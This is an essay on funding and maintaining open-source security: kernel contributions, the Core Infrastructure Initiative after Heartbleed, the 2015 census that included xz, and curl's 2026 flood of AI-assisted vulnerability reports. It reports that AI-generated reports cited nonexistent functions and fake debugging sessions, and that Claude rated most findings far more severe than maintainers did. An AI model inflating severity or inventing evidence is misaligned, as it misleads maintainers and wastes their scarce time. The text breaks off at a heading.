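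Companies pay for security work when a flaw would hurt them. Google, which has much to lose from an attack on its servers, paid Neel Mehta and runs a free testing service for open-source projects. It also employed Kees Cook, who by 2017 had organized the Kernel Self-Protection Project to make the Linux kernel harder to attack. Laura Abbott of Red Hat occasionally worked on the same project, outside her main job maintaining the kernel for the Fedora distribution. Much of this company-paid work protects everyone who uses Linux.

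A company will normally compare the cost of security work with its own losses and ignore everyone else's. Suppose an audit of a library costs $500,000 and would save each of 200 companies $10,000 in expected damage. The audit is worth $2 million to them together, but no single company has a reason to buy it. A company that sells a chip has more reason to pay for the chip's driver, because it gets most of the benefit. Open source can therefore attract a great deal of corporate money and still have too little for work whose benefits are spread thinly over many users.

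### Does paid work vindicate open source?

An advocate could reasonably reply that this is a success. Raymond's maxim doesn't require anyone to work for free, and openness allowed fierce competitors to pool their efforts. At least 227 employers supported work on the 6.19 kernel, and Intel, the largest, wrote only 11% of the changes. Each employer therefore got a complete kernel for a fraction of its cost. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman doubted that any other shared resource of this size had so many independent supporters. A proprietary system would have needed one owner to pay for everything, or a contract among hundreds of rivals.

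This argument is right about the kernel. Public code and a license that lets anyone use the result made the cooperation possible, and paying developers salaries doesn't make the kernel any less open source. Paid developers can also be the "many eyes" that review code. Developers at other companies could read and improve Cook's security work because it was public.

If people work on the code because companies need to change it, then the number of users no longer predicts how many will help. Corbet and Kroah-Hartman note that many companies that use the kernel never take part in developing it because they are content with it as it is. The kernel can do without their help because new chips arrive every year and their makers have to keep contributing. Companies have no such reason to return to a compression library or an implementation of an old protocol. Once it works, nearly all of its users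 are content, and the remaining work is reading old code and answering reports. OpenSSL was in much the same position before Heartbleed.

The Linux kernel shows what openness can achieve when many companies each want something different from the same program. It is poor evidence about a widely used library that few companies want to change. Someone assessing such a library would learn more by asking which companies employ its maintainers, and what work they pay for, than by counting downloads.

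Even in the kernel, money hasn't ended the shortage of reviewers. According to Vaughan-Nichols, Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, said during the 7.3 cycle that he and his colleagues were "completely overwhelmed". Company-paid developers and volunteers were sending patches faster than the maintainers could read them.

### Work that leaves no commit

LWN's tables measure accepted changes because those are easy to count. They omit the work of a maintainer who spends a day establishing that an alarming report is wrong, or a reviewer who talks a colleague out of a dangerous design. Most kernel patches go through several revisions, and many are never accepted, so much of the labor goes into code that ends up quite different or never appears in the kernel. Vulnerability triage is even harder to observe because finders and maintainers often discuss vulnerabilities in private until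 a fix is ready.

Counting changes also ignores how much work each one took. One mechanical cleanup repeated across 300 files may count as 300 changes, while a subtle security fix that took a month counts as one. *More development statistics*, a post on a blog site for kernel developers, recalls that managers' eyes lit up at the news that "some random API refactoring" had put its author in the top ten. If employers reward that ranking, they encourage work that produces many commits rather than reviewing, which produces none.

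Kernel developers have tried to correct for this. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, uses the networking mailing list to calculate a "review score", roughly the number of patches a person has reviewed minus the number they have posted. A negative score means that someone asks for more review than they give. The score measures a real imbalance, but it counts a careful reading and a quick approval equally. It also depends on kernel developers reviewing patches in public by email, and many projects have no comparable archive.

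Surveys can capture hours that commits don't show, but only for the people who answer. The 2020 survey's open invitation probably attracted contributors who cared about how open source is run. Contributors with the least time are the least likely to fill in a long questionnaire, and people who have given up maintaining a project may never receive one. Maintainers with a grievance about pay have a good reason to respond to a survey about it. These biases skew the averages in different directions, so nobody can correct them simply by adjusting the averages up or down.

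Survey averages also give equal weight to a student with one accepted patch and to the only maintainer of a library inside thousands of products. If Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou are right that 5% of developers create nearly all the value, a random sample of 1,200 contributors would include about 60 of them. The 2020 survey tried to reach more of these developers by contacting contributors to heavily used projects. How those few people spend their time, and whether anyone pays them for it, matters more for judging the software's safety than the average for everyone else.

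## What happened when money was added after Heartbleed

Seventeen days after OpenSSL disclosed Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit consortium that supports Linux and other shared software, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), a fund for widely used projects that few companies had a reason to maintain. CII funded OpenSSL, whose earlier problems were well documented, so researchers could compare the project before and after, although the funding wasn't an experiment.

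### Sharing the bill

The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) lists twelve companies as founding backers of the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cisco. Digital Trends counted thirteen, including Qualcomm, and reported that each had pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. Five more companies joined in May. At the same rate, their pledges would have brought the total to the $5.4 million reported in Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). By February 2015 the total was about $5.5 million, and the CII had committed roughly half of it, according to Kerner's *Linux Foundation's CII Continues to Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015).

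A joint fund eases the volunteer's dilemma. If eighteen companies split the $500,000 cost of a year's expert work on OpenSSL, each pays about $28,000.

A steering committee of backers, developers and others chose the projects, with advice from outside experts such as Bruce Schneier. In May 2014 the Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants, to OpenSSL, the login software OpenSSH, and the Network Time Protocol project (NTP), whose software keeps computers' clocks correct. OpenSSL got money for two full-time developers, and the Open Crypto Audit Project got money to audit OpenSSL's code. That October, in *CII aims to extend funding to other, critical and underfunded projects* (2014), the foundation invited any project to apply.

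Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited* describes how the CII judged applications three years in. It favored projects that mattered to internet security and had no other funding. Applicants set out milestones, and the CII could attach conditions or decline to renew a grant. Nicko van Someren of the CII told the magazine that it did pay for maintenance but preferred work of long-term value to "preserving the status quo". That preference is sensible for a small fund, but much security labor, especially triage, is ongoing maintenance.

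The NTP grants went badly. The CII funded both the original project and NTPsec, a hostile fork (a rival version built from a copy of the same code). By 2016 the two had together received $330,000, compared with $550,000 for OpenSSL. Linux Magazine judged that the money had done little about the staff shortage and had left two competing projects in place of one. The CII renewed neither grant for 2017.

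### The census that included xz

In 2015 the CII also tried to find the next OpenSSL before it failed. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, took the packages in a basic Debian installation, added others that worried them or their colleagues, and gave each one points for signs of risk:

| Sign of risk | Points |
|---|---|
| No website found | 1 |
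| Written mainly in C or C++ | 2 |
| Past CVEs | 1 for one, 2 for two or three, 3 for four or more |
| Contributors in the past year | 5 for none, 4 for one to three, 2 if unknown |
| Popular among Debian users | 1 |
| Exposed to attack | Up to 4 |

The points add up to 16, the maximum on the scale that the Linux Foundation (2015) announced that July. Packages that contained only data lost three points. Wheeler and Khakimov then personally reviewed the high-scoring packages and picked out eight that they found especially concerning. Four of these (bzip2, gzip, zlib and unzip) handle compressed files, as xz does.

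The census also covered xz. In *Revisiting the 2015 open source census*, Nesbitt (2026) found xz-utils on row 254 of 428 in the spreadsheet, with a score of 6, when the highest score was 13. A reviewer had commented, "Vital, a vulnerability here could be very serious," and noted the small number of committers. But the database used for contributor counts listed five people for xz in the past year, so xz got no points for that item, which had the most weight in the formula. Nesbitt thinks one person was doing the work. If the database had listed one to three contributors, xz would have scored 10, two points more than the XML library libxml2, which was on row 148.

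However, the OpenSSF, which later took over the CII's work, has a web page for the report, *Census I Whitepaper* (Wheeler and Khakimov, 2015), that lists xz-utils among the "riskiest" projects. That label may refer to the reviewers' own selection rather than to the scores. Either way, somebody had seen the danger nine years before the backdoor, yet Lasse Collin was still working unpaid when Jia Tan turned up. A grant might have paid for a colleague of his own choosing.

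Nesbitt also points out that a contributor count improves when an attacker joins. Tan's arrival would not have changed xz's score under the 2015 formula, because xz already had no points to lose for its contributor count. But several newer measures of project health still reward recent commits and active contributors, so Tan's work would have made xz look safer on those measures.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in the census is between Expat and libxml2, two libraries for reading XML, a common format for structured data. Both are widely used and written in C, and both had too few people. Expat topped the list with 13 points, and the reviewer noted that maintenance seemed to have stopped after 2012. According to Nesbitt, it received CII money as a result of the census and now has active maintainers. Libxml2 scored 8 and got no such help. Its only maintainer refused to keep handling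 confidential vulnerability reports, because triaging them without pay had become a part-time job, and then stepped down in 2025. The comparison is encouraging for funders, but it is only one pair, and Nesbitt chose it knowing both outcomes.

The census left out some projects, including sudo and polkit, which control who may act as a Linux machine's administrator. In 2021, researchers found a serious vulnerability that had been in sudo since 2011, and polkit had contained one since 2009. Later censuses had a different scope. ReversingLabs' *Census III study spotlights ongoing open source security challenges* describes the latest as a count of the libraries inside applications at more than 10,000 companies. Such a count could easily miss a library that comes with the operating system, as liblzma does.

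Even with a perfect list of projects to fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative could not have afforded to support them all. Nesbitt thinks a security engineer on each of the top 50 projects would have caught real flaws. At $150,000 a year each, those engineers would have cost $7.5 million a year, about four times the initiative's budget.

### OpenSSL with four full-time developers

OpenSSL changed quickly. In March 2015 Steve Marquess told Krebs on Security (2015) that four people were working on it full time, "doing just what needs to be done" instead of whatever brought in revenue. The Linux Foundation funded two of them through three-year fellowships, and OpenSSL's own foundation paid the other two from donations and commercial income.

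In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) measured how OpenSSL changed after Heartbleed. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, including the four full-time ones. The CII paid for the team's first in-person meeting, where they drafted policies on security, releases and coding style. From July 2014 a core member had to review every change, and from 2017 two people had to approve it. The 2014 rule would not have stopped Heartbleed, since Stephen Henson had reviewed the code that contained it, but a second reviewer might have. The number of unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the code, rose from 42 in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the one current in 2019.

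The count of known vulnerabilities went up steeply and then came down:

| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014–2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017–2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 OpenSSL flaws were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were older, and removing them made users safer. Someone who judged OpenSSL only by its CVEs would have wrongly concluded that the money made it worse.

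The later fall is harder to interpret. Reports came in about as often in 2017–2019 as in the four years before Heartbleed, when the average was 7.0 a year, but the later flaws were less severe. Developers may have removed most of the old flaws that the methods of the time could find, much as Ozment and Schechter saw in OpenBSD. Some outside researchers may also have turned to other work.

To measure changes in the code and in activity, Walden fitted two straight lines to each monthly series, one before a cutoff date and one after it:

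y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the measure in month t, c is the cutoff, and D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. α is the level just before the cutoff, τ is the sudden jump, β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the change in trend, and ε is whatever the lines don't explain. With the cutoff at April 2014, commits jumped by 122 a month from a level of 46. The number of monthly contributors jumped from about 7 to about 21.

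For the code itself, Walden set the cutoff at February 2015, because the plots showed a break there and the OpenSSL team had reformatted all its code that month. Formatting immediately became far more consistent, and the deepest nesting of one instruction inside another fell from 13 levels to 7. Tidier code is easier to review, but these changes mostly reflect the reformatting, which was already known. The deletions matter more for security. OpenSSL shrank by about 11%, partly because developers removed support for obsolete systems and for SSLv2, an old and insecure protocol.

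The method compares OpenSSL with a projection of its own past, so it can't separate the effect of the money from other changes after Heartbleed, including the sudden attention of security researchers worldwide. Marquess told Krebs that outsiders were looking for problems as well as the team. Testing tools were also improving. Only sixteen of OpenSSL's vulnerability records include the technique that found the flaw, and in all sixteen it was fuzzing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which CII money did not pay for, found nine of those flaws.

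The audit by the Open Crypto Audit Project cost the CII $95,000. The auditors reported several possible flaws in 2016, two of which might have let an attacker run code, but OpenSSL credits them for only one published vulnerability. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund organized another audit, which found two flaws in version 1.1.1 in time for the team to fix them before release. Counts of vulnerabilities in released software leave out such flaws, even though keeping a flaw from reaching users is the best result an audit can have.

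The case for the money is strongest for triaging and fixing vulnerabilities, because publicity can bring in reports but can't do that work. There were 91 vulnerabilities in three years, or one every twelve days. The old team had left almost 1,500 issues unanswered, and it's hard to see how it could have kept that pace while relying on contracts for new features.

### Starting again from the same code

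Other developers replaced OpenSSL. The OpenBSD project created a fork called LibreSSL to improve the code's quality and security, and Google created BoringSSL for Android and Chrome. Both teams began by deleting old encryption methods and support for old systems.

A reader who commented on the Krebs article in 2015 gave an early sign that this worked. The reader wrote that LibreSSL's latest update had dealt with eleven published OpenSSL vulnerabilities, and that only five had required any change because the LibreSSL team had already fixed or removed the code behind the others. This is an admirer's account of a single update, but the logic is good, because attackers can't exploit code that has been removed.

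Forks also create more work. Three teams have to triage and fix any flaw in code that all three libraries inherited. Google could take on this work because BoringSSL served its own products, and OpenBSD could because its team had long audited code. NTP had too few people to split between projects. Most users kept using OpenSSL anyway. Five years after Heartbleed, it was still the most common library of its kind on public web servers, so repairing it did more for the typical website than replacing it.

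### Successors

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, succeeded the CII in 2020 and now has 116 members. Alpha-Omega, a program associated with it, pays for targeted security work such as audits and tools.

Germany's government used public money to set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, a few months after a severe flaw was found in log4j, a library that many Java programs use to record their activity. The fund became part of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. The fund signs contracts of at least €50,000, with no upper limit, for six to 24 months of maintenance or development, and its portfolio has reached 187 projects. One minimum-value contract for each would total about €9.4 million, well above the total the CII's backers had pledged by 2015. The agency also runs a fellowship that pays developers directly and a program for finding and fixing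 critical vulnerabilities.

### Funded and unfunded projects compared

As more projects received money, researchers could compare them with projects that received none. *O$$ Security* (2024), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked at the 1,000 most popular Python packages and the 1,000 most popular JavaScript packages. It used Scorecard, an automatic tool that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10.

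DFRLab asked whether more money means better security, and its answer was "kind of". Python packages with organizational sponsorship on GitHub, or with money through the platforms Open Collective or Tidelift, scored about a point or more higher than unfunded ones. For JavaScript packages, only organizational GitHub sponsorship and Open Collective funding were associated with better scores overall. Sponsoring individual developers seemed to make no difference.

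The comparison can't show whether the funding or the good security practices came first, since a well-run project is more likely to have someone who applies for grants. Some of the link between funding and Scorecard scores is also automatic, because Tidelift required its projects to publish a security policy and Scorecard gives points for having one.

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) tried to estimate the causal effect of the Sovereign Tech Fund's support. The paper covers four of the fund's earliest projects: Python's package index, the Ruby language's package tools, tools for the Fortran language, and curl, a program and library for transferring data. Domenech Burin matched the projects' twelve repositories with 62 unfunded ones that were similar in popularity and in how much other software depended on them.

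The analysis used a method called generalized synthetic control. It first finds patterns over time that the unfunded repositories share, such as a general rise in activity. It then works out how closely each funded repository followed those patterns before its contract, and uses this to predict what would have happened afterwards without the money. The difference between the real figures and the prediction is the estimated effect. Domenech Burin estimated the effects, δ, on a logarithmic scale, and (e^δ − 1) × 100 turns them into percentages:

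| Measure | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Changes proposed | +138% | 0.038 |
| Changes accepted | +176% | 0.040 |
| Issues opened | +249% | 0.0001 |
| Issues closed | +127% | 0.156 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.935 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.059 |

The paper found a significant rise in activity by the usual standard of a p-value below 0.05, but no significant effect on closed issues, contributors or releases. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the money had no effect. Domenech Burin interprets the results to mean that the money got existing contributors to do more but did not bring in new ones or clear the backlog.

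That is plausible, but "no significant effect" is compatible with a wide range of effects here. The estimate for closed issues is a large increase that could not be distinguished from chance. For contributors, the p-value implies a margin of error from roughly half as many people to twice as many. The twelve repositories also belong to only four projects, so the evidence is weaker than a sample of twelve suggests.

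An increase in activity is close to what the contracts paid for. The curl contract, for example, covered 122 known bugs, and fixing them requires commits. The paper does not measure whether the software became more secure. Its analysis also could not separate contracts for new features from those for clearing old problems. Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, writes that the best comparison group would have been projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund. However, those projects had not agreed to the use of their data for research.

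A fund could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing at random among good applicants when it can't pay them all. DFRLab raises the idea and thinks a serious funder might be willing to run such a trial. The trial would still need a better measure of security than commits or CVEs, perhaps how long projects take to fix a reported flaw.

### Whether payment drives volunteers away

A different objection is that paying some contributors may discourage others. Someone who reviews code for pleasure may lose interest once a colleague gets a salary for it. If enough volunteers leave, a grant buys less labor than it appears to.

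Paying some developers did not obviously drive volunteers away from OpenSSL. Walden counted 51 authors in the sixteen years before Heartbleed and 554 in the five and a half years after it. Most of the newcomers made a single commit, but even without one-time authors the number rose from 41 to 223. Part of the increase must be due to publicity and to the project's move to GitHub, which was meant to attract more developers. Some of the new authors were probably paid by their employers. The figures therefore rule out a mass departure, but they can't show how many volunteers would have come if nobody had received a salary. The question is also open for the German fund, because Domenech Burin's estimate for contributors has a wide margin of error.

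Crowding out may matter less for security than for other work, because volunteers spend so little time on security. Suppose ten volunteers each give a project ten hours a week and spend 2.27% of that time on security, the average in the Linux Foundation's 2020 survey. Together they do a little over two hours of security work a week. One full-time specialist does forty, so the project would gain security work even if all ten volunteers left. But it would lose nearly a hundred hours of other work each week, along with the people most likely to become its next maintainers.

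A more practical worry is that the work may stop when the payments end. Tidelift paid the maintainers of 26 projects to improve their Scorecard ratings, and the ratings rose steadily over twenty months. When asked whether they would continue without the money, 55% were neutral or said they were unlikely to. OpenSSL may be an example of work stopping this way. Its developers recorded fixes for bugs found by Coverity's code analyzer from 2006 until January 2009, then none until May 2014. A US Homeland Security program to harden open-source software ran from 2006 to 2009. The matching dates don't prove that the work stopped because the support did, but funding a task for three years when it lasts as long as the software makes that outcome more likely.

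### Money after disasters

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and has worked on it full time since 2019. In his May 2026 blog post *The pressure*, he wrote that he is "jealous of those projects that shipped a horrible bug" because some of them then got the money to hire several full-time engineers. He sometimes thinks curl would be better off if it had shipped such a bug. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, and its last high-severity vulnerability dates from October 2023.

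The record mostly supports him. OpenSSL got money for salaries within weeks of Heartbleed. The CII also supported Bash, a standard Linux command program, after the Shellshock vulnerability of September 2014 made it notorious, and the log4j vulnerability helped persuade governments to pay. But there are exceptions. Expat got help because of a spreadsheet, and curl was one of the German fund's first projects, although a contract for a list of tasks helps a maintainer less than permanent colleagues would. The email encryption program GnuPG had no such disaster, but the CII committed $60,000 to its developer, Werner Koch, in January 2015. After the news site ProPublica described Koch's struggle for funding in February, individual donors gave him €120,000, about twice as much as the CII had committed.

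Funders act reasonably when they respond to disasters. A disaster shows that a library matters and that too few people maintain it, which was hard to establish from public data in the census. But this information comes too late for the users already harmed, and funding that follows disasters gives nothing to the careful maintainers who prevent them.

Funding a project right after a disaster also makes the grant look more effective than it is. Suppose a disastrous flaw comes to light in a library once every ten years on average, at random, whatever anyone does. A three-year grant that starts right after one of these flaws has a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) of ending before the next one appears, so it will probably look like a success even though it changed nothing. The absence of a second Heartbleed is therefore weak evidence that the money worked, although OpenSSL did improve in other ways, since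 its developers removed dozens of old flaws.

Stenberg asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work. He added that he did not expect anything significant to change.

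## What happened when AI made finding flaws cheap

Curl needed more developers in May 2026 because vulnerability reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. People had used AI to prepare nearly all of them. This surge is unusually good evidence for testing Linus's law because the older statistics couldn't separate insecure code from code that many people had searched. In 2025 and 2026, the number of people able to search competently jumped within months because they could ask an AI model to read a program, while the number of maintainers grew far more slowly.

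The test is imperfect because the models improved while more people began using them, and because people using the same model are not independent readers. But the change was large and sudden, and Daniel Stenberg documented it at curl almost week by week.

### Junk reports and the end of a bounty

Finding a plausible flaw used to take enough work to limit the number of reports. By 2025, someone could ask a chatbot for a security problem in curl and submit the answer without checking it. In a talk described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. The maintainers therefore had to read three to five times as many reports to find each real flaw.

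A May 2025 report described an attack through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It attributed the attack to a function that did not exist in curl and included a fake debugging session. Stenberg wasted a lot of time on it. In his weekly email of December 20, 2025, he mentioned twelve submissions in a week through the bounty platform HackerOne. None of them were confirmed, although some good reports arrived too.

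Stenberg suspected that people were doing it for the money. Curl's bounty paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. He tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026. By Stenberg's count, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 since April 2019, so it had worked well for most of that time. The project also moved its reports to GitHub, which proved to be a mistake. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would return to HackerOne on March 1, without rewards.

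### Better reports, and more of them

The reports changed in March, and by April junk was no longer a problem. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs.

Ending the bounty may have discouraged some junk reports, but it can't explain why so many people now sent good ones without pay. Better AI models can explain that change. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, quotes Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF, who dates it to the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws.

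By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg's weekly email of May 18 describes a national holiday on which 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, curl took two months to receive that many. The project had gained many people who found flaws, but no comparable group who offered to fix them. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), report no such increase in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes.

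In *The pressure*, his post from May, Stenberg writes that for each report he has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write an advisory for users, and discuss all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. According to the slides, this takes "hours to days", and better reports take longer.

If a project receives 30 reports a month and each takes eight hours, the reports take 240 hours. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the reports alone would occupy one and a half people, before any work on ordinary bugs or code review. At two hours each they would take 60 hours, and at two working days each they would need three people. If 15% of the reports describe real vulnerabilities, the project gets four or five a month and, at eight hours per report, spends more than 50 hours for each one.

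Finding flaws with AI costs very little. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour of an engineer's time each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of fixes.

The flaws in curl were real, though mostly minor. In his weekly email of June 12, 2026, Stenberg predicted that curl would publish more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined. The June release fixed 18, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reported that one of them had been in the code since March 2001. Given the average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in other projects, about one flaw in 470 would last that long. The curl flaw had gone undetected through years of fuzzing,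 paid audits and a bug bounty, in one of the most carefully checked programs of its kind.

The October release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one in three years. That flaw could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, although Stenberg considers the conditions for an attack extremely difficult to meet. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with Anthropic's new scanning service, and curl moved the release up by two weeks. In June, Stenberg had projected more than 70 CVEs for the whole year, not far short of the 87 vulnerabilities confirmed in almost seven years of the bounty.

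### A month off

The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026, except under paid support contracts. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) told everyone else that if they had an emergency, the maintainers would "read about it in August".

Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relieved within days of starting the pause, took holidays, and returned to code they had neglected because the reports had taken up all their time. One person emailed a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. No emergency arose, and several other projects took time off too.

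Stenberg thought the exemption might persuade some worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. He concluded that companies weren't worried. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain their decision very well, because a contract would have specifically protected the buyer, not just users in general. Many companies may not have known that they depended on curl or that its inbox was closed.

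Stenberg would be surprised if attackers had benefited, but he admitted it was too early to know. The high-severity flaw reached curl on September 15, and the team confirmed it within hours. If Anthropic had reported it in early July, the report would have waited about a month. The pause was therefore a reasonable risk, and how much harm it did depended on which flaws happened to be reported during it.

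Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, first argued that the pause went too far, but changed his mind days later. Valsorda (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers used to owe reporters a quick response because reporters offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers can run the same models as the reporters, and so can attackers. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and only people a project's maintainers already trust can do that for them. He could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

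### One flaw, many finders

Curl's experience was common. Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from 27 of them said yes, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, and those with a problem were more likely to answer. But OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine reports and inquiries a month to roughly 70. If each took eight hours, they would fill three and a half full-time jobs, almost as many as OpenSSL's full-time team had in 2015. In *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, a post on GitHub's blog, Evans (2026) reports record use of the site's private channel for reporting flaws.

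Many of these reports describe the same flaws. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities.

As readers get better at finding flaws, reports increase faster than discoveries, so more of them are duplicates. In the earlier example, ten people each have a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, and at least one finds it about 40% of the time. If everyone reports what they find, the maintainers get an average of half a report per flaw. If AI raises each person's chance to 50%, at least one finds the flaw 99.9% of the time, and the average rises to five reports per flaw. The group finds two and a half times as many flaws, but the maintainers receive ten times as many reports. If all ten use the same model, and it finds a given flaw either for all of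 them or for none, they find only half of the flaws but still send the same number of reports on average.

Duplicates also help answer Rescorla's question about whether searching for flaws makes users safer. His answer depended on r, the chance that criminals would find a flaw if defenders left it alone. When several researchers with ordinary access to AI find the same flaw within weeks, r must be high for criminals with the same tools. Leaving such flaws alone does little to protect users, which strengthens the case for searching, as long as someone fixes the flaws it finds.

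### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic has searched more open-source projects than any single curl reporter could, and it publishes how many of its findings lead to fixes. A message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list preserves the numbers from May, and Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) gives those for November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
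| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and projects patched about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

In May, Anthropic could reasonably answer that most maintainers had not had time, since finders usually give them 90 days before publishing the details. By November that explanation was much weaker. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the May total, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic may have missed patches that projects released without an announcement, and maintainers may have decided that some flaws weren't worth fixing.

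The number of fixes is uncertain. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside it. At the time, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed. By the ledger's count, projects had fixed about 9% of the reported flaws that Anthropic had not withdrawn. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

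Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of its checked findings were valid. Curl's results suggest that much of this dispute is about what counts as valid. In early November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three described no bug, and one had the problem backwards. So 91% of the findings pointed to a real defect, but only 11% to a vulnerability. The success rate therefore depends on whether the person checking asks only if a bug exists or, as a maintainer, has to decide whether to warn billions of users.

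Two earlier searches of curl had similar results. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines. By Garrity's summary, one of the five vulnerabilities claimed from that scan was confirmed. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues, one of which the curl project treated as a vulnerability. The models also tend to exaggerate severity. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

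Organizations with paid staff repaired their code much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw. The figures come from the company selling the tool and don't show how many flaws those customers left unfixed. Still, Firefox is open source and Mozilla had employees it could assign to the job, so openness by itself doesn't slow repair.

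### Which part of the maxim held

Raymond claimed that enough eyeballs would make all bugs shallow. Once AI tools capable of reviewing code became plentiful, they found flaws that had survived for decades, as his slogan implies. Their findings also show that curl had had far too few human readers, even though it had billions of installations and its code had been public for nearly thirty years.

Raymond's longer version of the maxim added that the fix would be obvious to someone. This holds fairly well at curl, where, according to Stenberg's slides, a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. It holds less well elsewhere, since Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Triage, which the maxim leaves out, now takes much of the maintainers' time. In the 1990s, when finding problems depended on human attention, Torvalds told Raymond that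 finding a problem was harder than fixing it. By May 2026, Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching to be the limiting steps, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

The volunteer's dilemma explains both the old shortage of people looking for flaws and the new surplus. In a group of ten, each member searches only 7% of the time when the effort of searching is half as large as the benefit. When the effort falls to a hundredth of the benefit, each searches 40% of the time, so about four people do a job that needs one. AI has moved the search for flaws toward the second case. It has reduced the effort of triage much less, and only a few people have the knowledge and authority to do that work. According to Stenberg, the median project has one maintainer.

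Curl is now trying to get more people to help with that step too. Since October 26, 2026, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public on GitHub, where anyone can comment on whether a flaw is real, propose a fix or check the advisory. Stenberg expects the same amount of work per report but hopes to share it among more people. Attackers can read about a flaw before users have a fix, but he accepts that risk for less serious flaws, which made up over 90% of submissions in recent years.

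This applies Linus's law to triage, and it will show whether people who enjoy finding flaws will also help with the duller work of judging them. The first large batch was demanding. Curl's maintainers worked through all 45 of Anthropic's reports within days, and eleven of the problems still had no fix when Stenberg wrote about them.

### Can AI do the rest?

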